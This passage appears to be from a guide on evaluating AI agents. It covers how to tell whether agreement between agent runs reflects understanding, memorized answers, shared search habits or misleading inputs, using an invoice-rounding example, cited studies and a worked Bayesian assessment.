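If an agent does worse after renaming, but not on comparable newer tasks, its earlier agreement is weaker evidence of understanding, and a larger drop weakens it more. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the disguised tasks was about three quarters of the original, so familiar names and layout don't explain most of its success. The drop can be much larger on a single task. If all ten invoice patches were right on the original program but only two were right after renaming, most of the original agreement probably came from memory.

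If renaming makes no difference, an evaluator can at most rule out memory as the explanation, and only if the agent didn't recognize the renamed program. A search habit could still lead to the same fix, and a customer's mistaken request to round only at the end would still mislead the agent.

An agent can also remember an answer and understand it. A programmer who remembers fixing the invoice bug years ago may know exactly why the fix worked, and would notice if a new tax rule made it wrong. Evidence of recall therefore leaves open whether an agent understands the task, and to find out, the evaluator needs a version on which the remembered fix fails.

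## Checking for shared search habits

An agent that has never seen the invoicing program can still write the same patch ten times out of habit, and renaming the program's files would not reveal this.

Open-ended tasks show more about an agent's search habits than bug fixes with a clear end point. If a run stops at its first idea for fixing a bug, researchers learn little about what else the agent might have tried. When an agent can keep improving its score for days, they can see whether it ever moves on from its first idea.

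### Eight runs in five regions

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that repeatedly writes a program, receives a score and uses the score to decide what to try next. They ran it eight times on a programming contest problem, each time with the same model and an empty folder. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained wide even after a lot of extra computation.

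To see what the runs were trying, Cai and colleagues made a map of their programs in three steps:

1. A language model rewrote up to 51 programs from each run as written specifications, which removed differences in coding style.
2. The same model compared the specifications three at a time and ranked the pairs by how similar their approaches were.
3. An algorithm placed the programs on a flat map so that the distances matched the rankings as well as possible.

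Across five tasks, the maps correctly predicted 85% of the rankings that Cai and colleagues had held back, compared with 50% for guessing. On the contest problem, the programs formed five clusters, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins, and each run mostly stayed in one. The number five means little, since the clustering method produces as many clusters as the user requests. Stronger evidence for the basins is that the runs stayed where they had settled and that a second mapping method gave a similar picture. Not every task has clear basins, though. On a scheduling task, the clusters overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them.

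Cai and colleagues then tried to get runs out of their basins using fork-and-flush. This method begins with four agents in empty folders and keeps the one with the best score. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it starts four branches, each with a copy of that agent's files but an empty conversation history. Each branch works for about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues alone.

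They tested this on 13 tasks, rescaling each task's scores to run from 0 to 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs with the same total budget. It had the highest average on every task except a code-breaking problem, where uninterrupted runs did best.

Both parts of the method raised the average score on the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested them separately. The average was 0.45 for a single run, 0.55 with clearing alone, 0.57 with branching alone and 0.71 with both. However, clearing alone lowered the average score on five of the 11 tasks, including the contest problem, so the old conversation is not the only thing that keeps a run in its basin. In one run on a task about packing shapes into a rectangle, all four branches had cleared histories. One jumped 43 times as far across the map as a typical step,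 but the other three hardly moved. The inherited files or the model's own tendencies may have led those three back to the same idea.

The eight runs on the contest problem differed only in their random choices, so the spread in their scores shows how much the outcome depended on where each run's search happened to settle. Someone who saw only the run that scored 68 would have badly underestimated the agent.

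The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about agreement between runs. If a run seldom leaves the region where it settles, ten runs that settle in the same region are more like ten samples of the agent's first idea than ten searches for a solution. Their agreement is weak evidence that the task requires that solution or that nothing better exists.

Runs can also agree because a task is too hard for them. Cai and colleagues gave three small Qwen models logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables and scored them on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 1 matches a strong conventional solver. Scores varied most between runs when the average was about 0.5, and very little when it was close to 0 or 1. This is partly because scores can hardly go below 0 or above 1, so they have little room to vary when their average is near either end. Still, evaluators should check how good the results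 are before they interpret the agreement.

### The ideas that research agents try first

A harness can create a search habit even when the model stays the same. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analyzed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. For up to the first five ideas in each run, they recorded which type of machine-learning model the agent planned to train. With OpenAI's o3 in a harness called AIDE, the two most common types made up 70% of these ideas. With o3 in another harness, the four most common types made up 68%.

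Agents with more varied first ideas also tended to win more medals, but better models might have both more varied ideas and more skill. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore deliberately reduced the variety. They ran the model DeepSeek R1 in two harnesses on 22 of the competitions, with ten random seeds, using either the normal prompts, which encouraged different ideas, or altered prompts that asked for similar ones. With the altered prompts, the share of competitions in which the agents' first five ideas included at most two types rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one harness and 8.4 in the other.

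Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that about half of this fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with the altered prompts repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods and more often produced a valid entry. An evaluator who saw only the repeated T5 failures might have concluded that the agent could not do the task, even though it could with another method.

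Raising the temperature does not reliably break a search habit. Audran-Reiss and colleagues separately tested several temperatures and found no effect on the medal rate, but they did not establish how much the temperature changed the variety of ideas.

The evidence that variety improves results is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, with the same language model, agents that explored more widely tended to do better. In a later study, also called *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same model, code editor and budget of 100 steps on 18 machine-learning research tasks, for 324 runs. But the number of distinct kinds of solution a run tried, relative to its length, had a correlation of only 0.01 with the run's final improvement.

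This may be partly because Zou and colleagues pooled all the tasks. The average improvement was below 0.06 for every agent on one task and above 0.79 for every agent on another, so differences between tasks could hide a relationship within individual tasks. They also found that an agent that kept only changes that immediately raised its score did almost as well overall as the best agent, which searched much more broadly. This simple strategy worked best on tasks where many small changes helped and poorly where few did. An agent that started with the simple strategy and searched more broadly once it stopped improving did better than either.

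Narrow search is sometimes the efficient choice, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator treats the result as if the agent had considered the alternatives.

Changing the model may not widen the search much either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with human papers in the same research areas. On its measure of breadth, the AI ideas averaged 0.554 and the human papers 0.599. Comparing ideas from different language models gave 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap. Many models similarly use the same metaphor for time, comparing it to a river.

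Agents can also find the same ideas and still differ greatly in ability. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access, but almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published methods. The baseline was 3,290 steps, and the models' best results ranged from 2,726 steps for Claude Fable 5 to 3,240 for Kimi K2.7. According to Prime Intellect, the models differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, or blamed the idea for a failure caused by a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and returned to old ideas when the rest of the program had changed.

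### Agents against random search

If a search that uses no language model reaches the same result as the agents, a habit of the model isn't needed to explain that result. Li (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Over 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments to design a system that detects collisions in dashcam videos. They chose a pretrained model to process the images, a way to combine information over time, and a method for training the system. For comparison, Li trained 172 systems with randomly chosen settings.

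After 50 experiments, the agents' best system scored 0.985 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best random one scored 0.965. After 100, the scores were 0.985 and 0.975. This looks like a small but clear advantage for the agents, but the comparison is weak for several reasons:

- The count of 50 starts after the last of several bugs was fixed. The agents had already run more than 7,000 experiments by then and could see a leaderboard of earlier results, while the random search started from nothing.
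- When Li put the agents' own later experiments in random order, the best score after 50 was 0.988. The order in which the agents tried their ideas therefore gave them no advantage.
- The paper gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above.

The random search still helps interpret the agents' agreement. Both agents came to favor V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video, and the 100 best systems all used it. The best of the random systems also used it, so the model suited this task. The agents' agreement alone would be weaker evidence of this, because both saw the same leaderboard and may have shared a habit. In 31 random experiments on a second set of collision videos, a different model did best, so an agent with a fixed preference for V-JEPA 2 would have done worse there.

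A baseline that samples from a language model can't rule out shared search habits. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems for improving programs with two simple methods, one of which draws many programs from a language model and keeps the best. In every setting, at least one simple method matched or beat the elaborate system on the same budget. This suggests that the elaborate systems' extra components added little, but all of the methods used a language model and could have shared its preferences. The paper also found that changing the space of possible solutions improved the results of both simple and elaborate methods. Two different systems may therefore agree because someone gave them the same space to search.

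### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model tries?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may be one source of search habits. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and successful attempts become more likely. Suppose a model handles rounding bugs with fix A half the time, fix B 30% of the time and fix C 20% of the time. Two runs then choose the same fix 38% of the time. If A succeeds most often in training, the shares might become 96%, 3% and 1%. Two runs would then match 92% of the time, even though the model had learned no new fix.

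The drawback appears on a task where A is wrong. Before training, at least one of ten runs would almost certainly try B or C. After training, the chance of that would be only about one in three.

Researchers disagree about how well this describes real training. They usually measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With k = 1 it measures how reliable the model is, and with a large k it indicates what the model can do at all. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current training of this kind does not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning, and that trained models remain limited to what their base models could already do. Trained models often beat their base models on the first attempt, but with many attempts they did no better and sometimes did worse.

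*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later found the same pattern on a small scale, using 29 grade-school math problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 random attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. About 24% of its individual attempts were right, so training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. But the paper also found a modest gain in reasoning from longer training, on top of a larger gain from better formatting.

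*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that developers can move the limit by choosing the sequence of training problems well. It explains that the usual limit arises because training reinforces successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from the hardest problems if it never solves them in practice. A sequence could get around this if the earlier problems teach the model enough to solve a later one occasionally.

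Evaluators have to deal with narrowing even if training can add new abilities, because a model can gain some new methods and still use one of them almost every time. Results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence of how far training has extended the abilities of the largest current models. If the base model is available, evaluators can also use the comparison suggested earlier, of one model before and after post-training, to check whether the trained model tries fewer kinds of solution and solves fewer problems when both have many attempts.

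### A convergence check from statistics

Statisticians face a similar problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores a probability distribution by a series of random steps. A chain of steps can stay in one region for so long that it seems to have found the whole distribution. In 1992 Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed starting several chains from widely spread points, then comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. For chains of n steps each, their statistic in its simplest form is

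R̂ = √{[(n − 1)W/n + b]/W},

where W is the average variance within a chain and b is the variance of the chains' averages. If every chain has explored the same distribution, the averages are close together, b is small and R̂ is close to 1. Statisticians have traditionally accepted values below about 1.1, and many now require 1.01.

Suppose four chains of 100 steps each have averages of 10, 12, 18 and 20, and the variance within each is 4. The variance of the averages is 22.7, so R̂ = √[(3.96 + 22.7)/4], or about 2.6. The chains have clearly not mixed, which a single chain would not have shown.

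Now suppose all four chains start near 10 and stay there, with averages of 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1. R̂ is then almost exactly 1, even if half of the distribution lies around 20. The statistic can't detect a region that no chain has visited, so Gelman and Rubin wanted starting points more spread out than the distribution itself. Ten agent runs from one starting point can likewise agree without having explored the alternatives.

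An evaluator can apply the check to agents by treating each run as a chain and using the scores of its individual attempts, leaving out the first half of the run. The best score so far is unsuitable because it can only rise. A large R̂ means the runs settled in different places, as they did on the contest problem. The usual cutoffs don't apply to agents, however, because a well-designed chain eventually becomes independent of its starting point, while an agent remembers its earlier work and tries to improve on it.

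The formula also fails when every result is identical. If ten runs all write the same patch, the results don't vary within or between runs, so R̂ is zero divided by zero. For the invoice bug, Gelman and Rubin's advice about starting points is more useful than their formula.

### Trying to break the habit

Long runs are expensive. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, one run used roughly $60 to $1,000 of computation. An evaluator who can afford only ten runs will usually learn more about shared search habits by starting the runs in different ways than by starting them all the same way.

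The simplest change is to start the runs from different workspaces. One run could begin with the original invoicing program, another with a colleague's half-finished fix that rounds every line, and a third with a program that calculates its totals in a different place. The task must be solvable from each version, and none should contain the finished answer. If the runs all end with programs that produce the same totals, their agreement does not depend on one particular starting workspace. If each run just completes the fix it found in its folder, the agent is probably following the files more than the task.

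The evaluator can also assign a different first approach to each run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with teams of nine Claude agents working on how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. When each agent had a different direction, the team kept exploring a wider range of ideas, improved faster and reached a higher final score. These agents shared a forum, which may have contributed to their settling on the same ideas, so an evaluator who wants to measure shared search habits should keep the runs separate.

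The assigned approach should be specific. Cai and colleagues told half of their branches to choose a different approach from the current one, without naming any. Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. Winning is a poor measure of whether a branch tried something new, but the result gives no reason to rely on a general request for originality. For the invoice bug, one run could start by calculating several invoices by hand, another by reading the tax rule and a third by tracing the code backwards from the wrong total. After that, each run should be free to change course. If they still reach the same patch, they will at least have examined the problem in different ways.

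Next, the evaluator can block the agent's preferred route. In the text competitions, this would mean forbidding T5. In the invoicing program, it could mean locking the file that all ten runs edited, if a programmer has confirmed that a correct fix is possible elsewhere. An agent that finds the other fix can do more than follow its usual route. Failure is harder to interpret, because the second route may be more difficult. Giving a few runs a hint about that route helps, since success would then suggest that the agent had the skill but did not think to use it there.

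Finally, the evaluator can compare the agent with a search that uses no language model. For a large design problem, the search could choose settings at random, with the same number of experiments as the agent and no access to its results. For the invoice bug, a short script could combine three places to round (each line, each tax rate and the final total) with four rounding rules, and run the tests on all twelve combinations. If only one combination passes, the tests alone could explain why ten successful runs agree. If seven pass, ten runs that chose among them independently and with equal probability would all pick the same one only about once in 40 million tries. Something besides the tests must then have led the runs to the same choice. It could be a correct reading of the tax rule or a habit of rounding at the end.

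## Testing whether the agent understands the task

An evaluator who has ruled out memory, habit and faulty inputs still has only indirect evidence that the agent understands the task. Psychologists had a similar problem with rats. A rat that always finds the food in a maze may know where the food is, or it may only know which way to turn. More successes from the same starting point can't distinguish the two, so in the 1940s psychologists began releasing rats from different places.

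### Places and turns

In a plus-shaped maze with food at the end of the west arm, a rat that starts in the north arm reaches the food by turning right at the junction. If the same rat starts in the south arm, it has to turn left, because a right turn would take it east.

The first experiments came out of a dispute about what animals learn. Edward Tolman believed that they form a map of their surroundings, while Clark Hull believed that they acquire habits, in which a stimulus such as the junction triggers a response such as a turn. In *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish started rats from both ends of the maze. The food stayed in the same arm for one group, which had to learn a place, and moved for the other so that the same turn always led to it. The group with the fixed food location learned much faster, as Goodman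 (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of this research.

Other psychologists soon found the opposite. Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats from a single starting point, in plain surroundings where the only landmark was a reflective disc. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. After a decade of conflicting results, Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever cues are available and are not by nature place learners or turn learners. They tend to learn places in a room full of distinctive objects and turns in a bare one.

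The amount of training also matters. When rats always start from one arm and are then tested from the opposite arm, most go to the old place after a little training but repeat the old turn after a lot. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which this shift happened between tests on day 8 and day 16. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh found that rats that had shifted to the turn went to the old place again when an anesthetic silenced a brain region involved in habits, so they still knew where the food was even though they had stopped acting on it.

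Testing with a new route can also mislead. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked a path that rats had learned and offered them others. About a third of the rats chose the most direct path to the food, which looked like evidence of a mental map. But a light had hung over the goal throughout, so critics argued that the rats might just have run toward it.

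In 1981 Richard Morris removed such cues with his water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. A rat can't see, hear or smell the platform, so it has to work out where the platform is from objects around the room. Rats that had learned to reach the platform from one side could swim to it from other sides almost immediately. In 1990 Howard Eichenbaum, Caroline Stewart and Morris tested rats with damage to a pathway serving the hippocampus, a region needed for memory of places. These rats could learn to reach the platform from a fixed starting point but had great difficulty reaching it from new ones.

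### Changing the surface and changing the rules

Testing from a new starting state covers only half of the working definition of understanding, because the agent's answer should also change when the rules change. Evaluators therefore need two kinds of change. The first alters the surface or the starting state but keeps the rules, as in the renamed repositories used to test for memory. The second alters a rule but keeps the surface, much as in the experiment with bugs that no longer existed. Combining them gives four conditions: the original task, a new surface, a new rule, and both.

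In the invoice case, suppose the faulty program rounds every line, while the law requires rounding only the final total. The evaluator edits the documentation to say that the law requires a rounded subtotal for each tax rate. Rounding every line is wrong under both rules, so the bug report still makes sense, but the correct patch is different.

Take an invoice with two items at €10.03 taxed at 20% and two at €10.07 taxed at 10%. With tax, they cost €12.036 and €11.077 each. The three ways of rounding give three totals:

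- Rounding every line gives 2 × 12.04 + 2 × 11.08, or €46.24, which is the faulty program's total.
- Rounding only the final total turns 24.072 + 22.154 into €46.23, which is right under the original law.
- Rounding a subtotal for each tax rate gives 24.07 + 22.15, or €46.22, which is right under the new law.

The table shows what the patched program should print under each explanation. In all four conditions, the bug report includes the customer's request to round only at the end. The request is harmless under the original law but a mistake under the new one.

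| Explanation | Original | New surface | New rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | €46.23 | €46.23 | €46.22 | €46.22 |
| Memorized answer | €46.23 | Often still €46.24, because the agent can't find the fix | €46.23, from the old fix | Wrong, either €46.24 or €46.23 |
| Search habit (round at the end) | €46.23 | €46.23 | €46.23 | €46.23 |
| Shared-input error (follow the customer's request) | €46.23 | €46.23 | €46.23 | €46.23 |

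Changing a task's surface details can expose a memorized answer, but the evaluator must change the rule to distinguish understanding from habit. The last two rows are identical, so telling them apart requires one more test, with the new rule but without the customer's request. Runs that the request had misled should now print €46.22, while runs that follow a habit should still print €46.23.

The condition with both changes is useful because an agent may handle each change separately but fail when they are combined. On the familiar program, it might remember where the rounding happens and only need to work out the new law. Real results will also be more mixed than those in the table. If six of ten runs print €46.22 under the new law and four print €46.23, the agent responds to the rule, but not reliably.

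Several controls make the results easier to interpret:

- **The new rule may be harder to program.** The evaluator can tell a few runs directly to round a subtotal for each tax rate. If they succeed, the earlier failures did not come from a lack of programming skill.
- **The agent may react to any edit.** Changing an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the format of invoice numbers, should leave the patch the same.
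- **The agent may follow a single cue, as the rats may have followed the light.** It might copy whatever the sentence containing "round" says. The evaluator can replace that sentence with several correctly calculated invoices, from which the agent has to infer the rule.
- **Any tests the agent can see must fit the new rule.** Otherwise the instructions and the tests contradict each other.

### Street maps and orbits

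Researchers have applied both kinds of change to models trained on a single subject whose rules they know exactly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The networks never saw a map, and learned to predict the next turn from a start, a destination and the preceding turns. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

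Legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

They therefore added two tests. The first checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The second checks whether it accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different corners. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on the first test, and 0.35 and 0.20 on two measures of the second. A network trained on random routes scored at least 0.99 on both measures of the second test but only 0.50 on the first, so it often treated one corner as two different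 places.

The weakness appeared when the researchers added detours by replacing some of the first network's turns with random legal ones. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random routes did much better, with 97% valid routes when half the turns were detours and 74% when three quarters were.

In a related study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one body.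 A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

That study also scored networks on whether they treated equivalent situations alike and whether they treated different situations differently. The second measure was needed because a network that gives the same answer to everything gets a perfect score on the first.

Two later papers complicate these results. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how positions were encoded. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbors. They gave a similar network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs. When this network received only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. When it received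 a longer history, it instead fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. Good predictions alone therefore could not show which of the two the network had learned.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the taxi network trained on random routes. They could read the taxi's current corner from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activity to encode a different corner. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led from the new corner to the destination. With a random corner, it did so in only 8%.

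On this account, the network made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of its position on the map, especially when it was far into a long trip and still far from the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, success on a test with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%. That supports their explanation, but most of the failures remained. They also found that the network trained on shortest routes had a much poorer internal map, from which they could read only 12.7% of corners with the same accuracy, so the original criticism still seems right for that network.

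An agent that fails after a surface change may lack the relevant knowledge, or may have it and fail to use it, as the overtrained rats did. If the agent fixes the renamed invoicing program once someone points out the right file, it probably knew how to round but couldn't find where to do it.

### Stating a rule and applying it

Asking the agent to explain the task would be easier, but a correct explanation may not be as good evidence of understanding as it often is for a person. This applies even if all ten runs quote the tax law correctly in their notes.

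*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same inference may fail for a model. A school exam can be short because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can therefore reveal whether a person understands the concept. If a model misunderstands in ways that people never do, it can answer the keystone correctly and still get the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

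"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong on a little over a quarter of the questions that asked them to recognize examples (the reported failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

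Some of these failures may be due more to the questions than to the models. The psychology examples were Reddit posts that experts had labeled for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, and people who can define a bias may also disagree about whether a post shows it. The paper argues that people would do better, but it relies on examples of mistakes rather than on human scores. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The gap between stating and using a rule is still worth testing, because the test takes little effort. The evaluator can ask each run to state the law and then compare its statement with the total its patch produces.

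### Answers that give way under pressure

Another way to test a repeated answer is to check how well it fits with what else the model knows. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples, a perfect score on the usual measure of self-consistency. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

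They then tried to predict which answers would hold up. For each fact they wrote about eight related questions. A question about who was vice-president of a mathematical society, for example, had neighbors about that person's career. If p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbors, the score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

A model that always gets the main question right and gets four neighbors right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time scores 0.77. If the model never gets one of the neighbors right, its score is zero.

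Among facts that the model had answered with full agreement, those with high scores were more stable. In one test with misleading peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 82.4% on the top 35% of facts and to 70.8% on the bottom 35%. The other three models showed similar gaps of 10 to 11 points. Agreement could not have predicted these gaps, because it was almost perfect in both groups. Accuracy also fell much less than in the first experiment, so how many answers change depends heavily on the kind of pressure.

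An agent that gives way may still know the answer, just as a person may reasonably have second thoughts after hearing several colleagues confidently name someone else. Asking the models to reconsider their answers recovered many of the losses, and on the bottom 35% of facts it raised Qwen3's accuracy from 70.8% to 83.5%. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the agent a way to check. In the invoicing program, for example, a code comment might call for rounding every line when the law in the documentation contradicts it. An agent that understands the task should consult the law and keep its patch.

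### Agents in unfamiliar environments

These studies mostly tested single answers or small specialized networks. Agents also have to find out how their environment works, and several recent benchmarks test whether they can. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, working hard does nothing for the player's career, but stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Agents play each game five or ten times and can learn from earlier attempts. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same.

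Agents often learned more slowly when a task's surface details changed, and the slowdown tended to be larger for weaker models. In the logs of a game about choosing dishes for a king, one GPT-5 Mini run kept picking dishes by their position on the menu, regardless of what the king had accepted or refused. Kimi K3 instead used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next.

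Knowing a rule did not always lead to a good score. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but it assigned rooms without planning ahead and left a later guest without a safe one. An evaluator who looked only at the score could have concluded that the agent never learned the rule.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2026) tested agents' knowledge separately from their task success by quizzing them after they had finished their tasks. The agents explored text-based buildings with locked doors and hidden objects, then answered questions such as which key fits which lock. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% of the tasks and answered 59% correctly. The two quiz scores are hard to compare because the correct answer to a question became "can't be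 known" if the agent had never seen the evidence, so an agent that explored less had a different answer key.

*TempoBench* (2025) found another gap, between following a system's steps and explaining them. Leading models predicted 75–96% of the steps correctly but did worse at identifying which conditions caused an outcome. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the real causes, but only about 48% of the conditions they named were real causes. An evaluator could similarly ask an invoicing agent which entries it could change without affecting the total.

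In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent has to open a locked door using one of three keys, and the key that works changes without warning. Only the blue key works for the first 20 episodes and only the green key works for the next 20, though the room looks the same. The red key matches the door but never works. The agent designed for the study keeps explicit beliefs about the rules and replaces them when they fail. It solved most episodes both before and after the switch. Two comparison agents rarely solved the two versions of the task that had further hidden rules.

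Silently switching the key tests something different from editing a tax law. The agent can't know about the new key in advance, so its first failure is weak evidence that it misunderstands the task. How soon it stops using the blue key is better evidence. In a coding task, the agent should normally be able to find the new rule before it submits its patch.

### Does passing these tests amount to understanding?

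Even if the agent prints the right total in all four conditions, sticks to its patch under pressure and can tell which entries matter, people disagree about whether it understands the task.

Some hold that no behavior could establish that an agent understands its task. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His replies could be perfect, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The best argument for this view is that the right behavior always has more than one possible cause. In 1981 Ned Block gave a more extreme example, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Crossed tests make such a table an unlikely explanation of the agent's success, because it would need a separate entry for every program under every law. But they don't answer Searle, because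 his rulebook could be as flexible as anyone likes.

Others think understanding consists in flexible performance. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that calling someone intelligent describes what they can do across many circumstances, not a hidden event in the mind. Teachers judge students this way because they can't observe students' thoughts directly. If a student applies a rule to new cases, notices when it doesn't apply and corrects mistakes, it is hard to say what understanding would add. The orbit study similarly judges what a network has learned by how it adapts to new tasks, partly because the network's internal workings are hard to interpret and may not reflect how it behaves on new data. It is difficult to decide how much flexibility is enough, and Mancoridis and colleagues add that a set of tests that is sufficient for people may not be sufficient for models.

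The working definition used for evaluators so far is a version of this second view, since its only criterion is what an agent's success depends on.

A third group wants evidence about mechanisms. Its best argument comes from the taxi network, whose illegal turns seemed to come from a nonsensical map until Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate one inside the network. They suggest two conditions for a model to represent the world: its internal structure must match that of its environment, and the model must use that internal structure. Such evidence can explain a failure and help predict where the next one will occur, but it is hard to get. The researchers had a complete street map to compare with the network's activity, while nobody has a similar map of everything a coding agent might need to know about a software project. Even a well-supported mechanism wouldn't satisfy Searle, who could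 treat it as a more detailed description of the rulebook.

Most capability claims can be evaluated without settling what "understand" means. For example, the crossed design directly tests the claim that the agent can repair rounding errors in unfamiliar invoicing programs when it can read the tax law, because that is a claim about performance. The claim that the agent will keep following the tax law in situations nobody has tested is broader. Evidence about mechanisms and a wider range of tests would help in evaluating it, but its truth doesn't depend on the definition of "understand" either.

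The dispute does matter for a claim such as "the agent understands tax law in the same sense as an accountant". On Ryle's view, enough varied tests could support the claim. Someone who asks for mechanisms would also want to know how the agent produces its answers, and Searle would consider both kinds of evidence insufficient.

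## Reaching and reporting a verdict on what the agent can or cannot do

After running all these checks, an evaluator can use Bayes' rule to combine the results and reach one verdict. The evaluator gives each explanation of the original agreement a starting weight, then multiplies that weight by the probability of each check's result if the explanation is true.

### A worked assessment

All the probabilities in this example are invented. The ten invoice patches give the right totals, and the evaluator considers the same four explanations as before. She starts by assigning 0.40 to understanding, 0.30 to a memorized answer because the program is public, and 0.15 each to a search habit and a shared-input error. Under the last explanation, the runs followed the customer's request to round only at the end, which happened to match the law. Each explanation makes ten similar patches likely, so the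 agreement hardly changes these probabilities.

The evaluator then gives the agent ten runs on a renamed program, ten on the original program with the usual file locked, and ten with a different tax law in the documentation. Each set of ten runs is one check, which succeeds if at least eight runs give the right totals. The middle columns show the probability of success under each explanation.

| Explanation | Starting weight | Renamed program | Usual file locked | New law | Weight after three successes |
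|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Memorized answer | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Search habit | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Shared-input error | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

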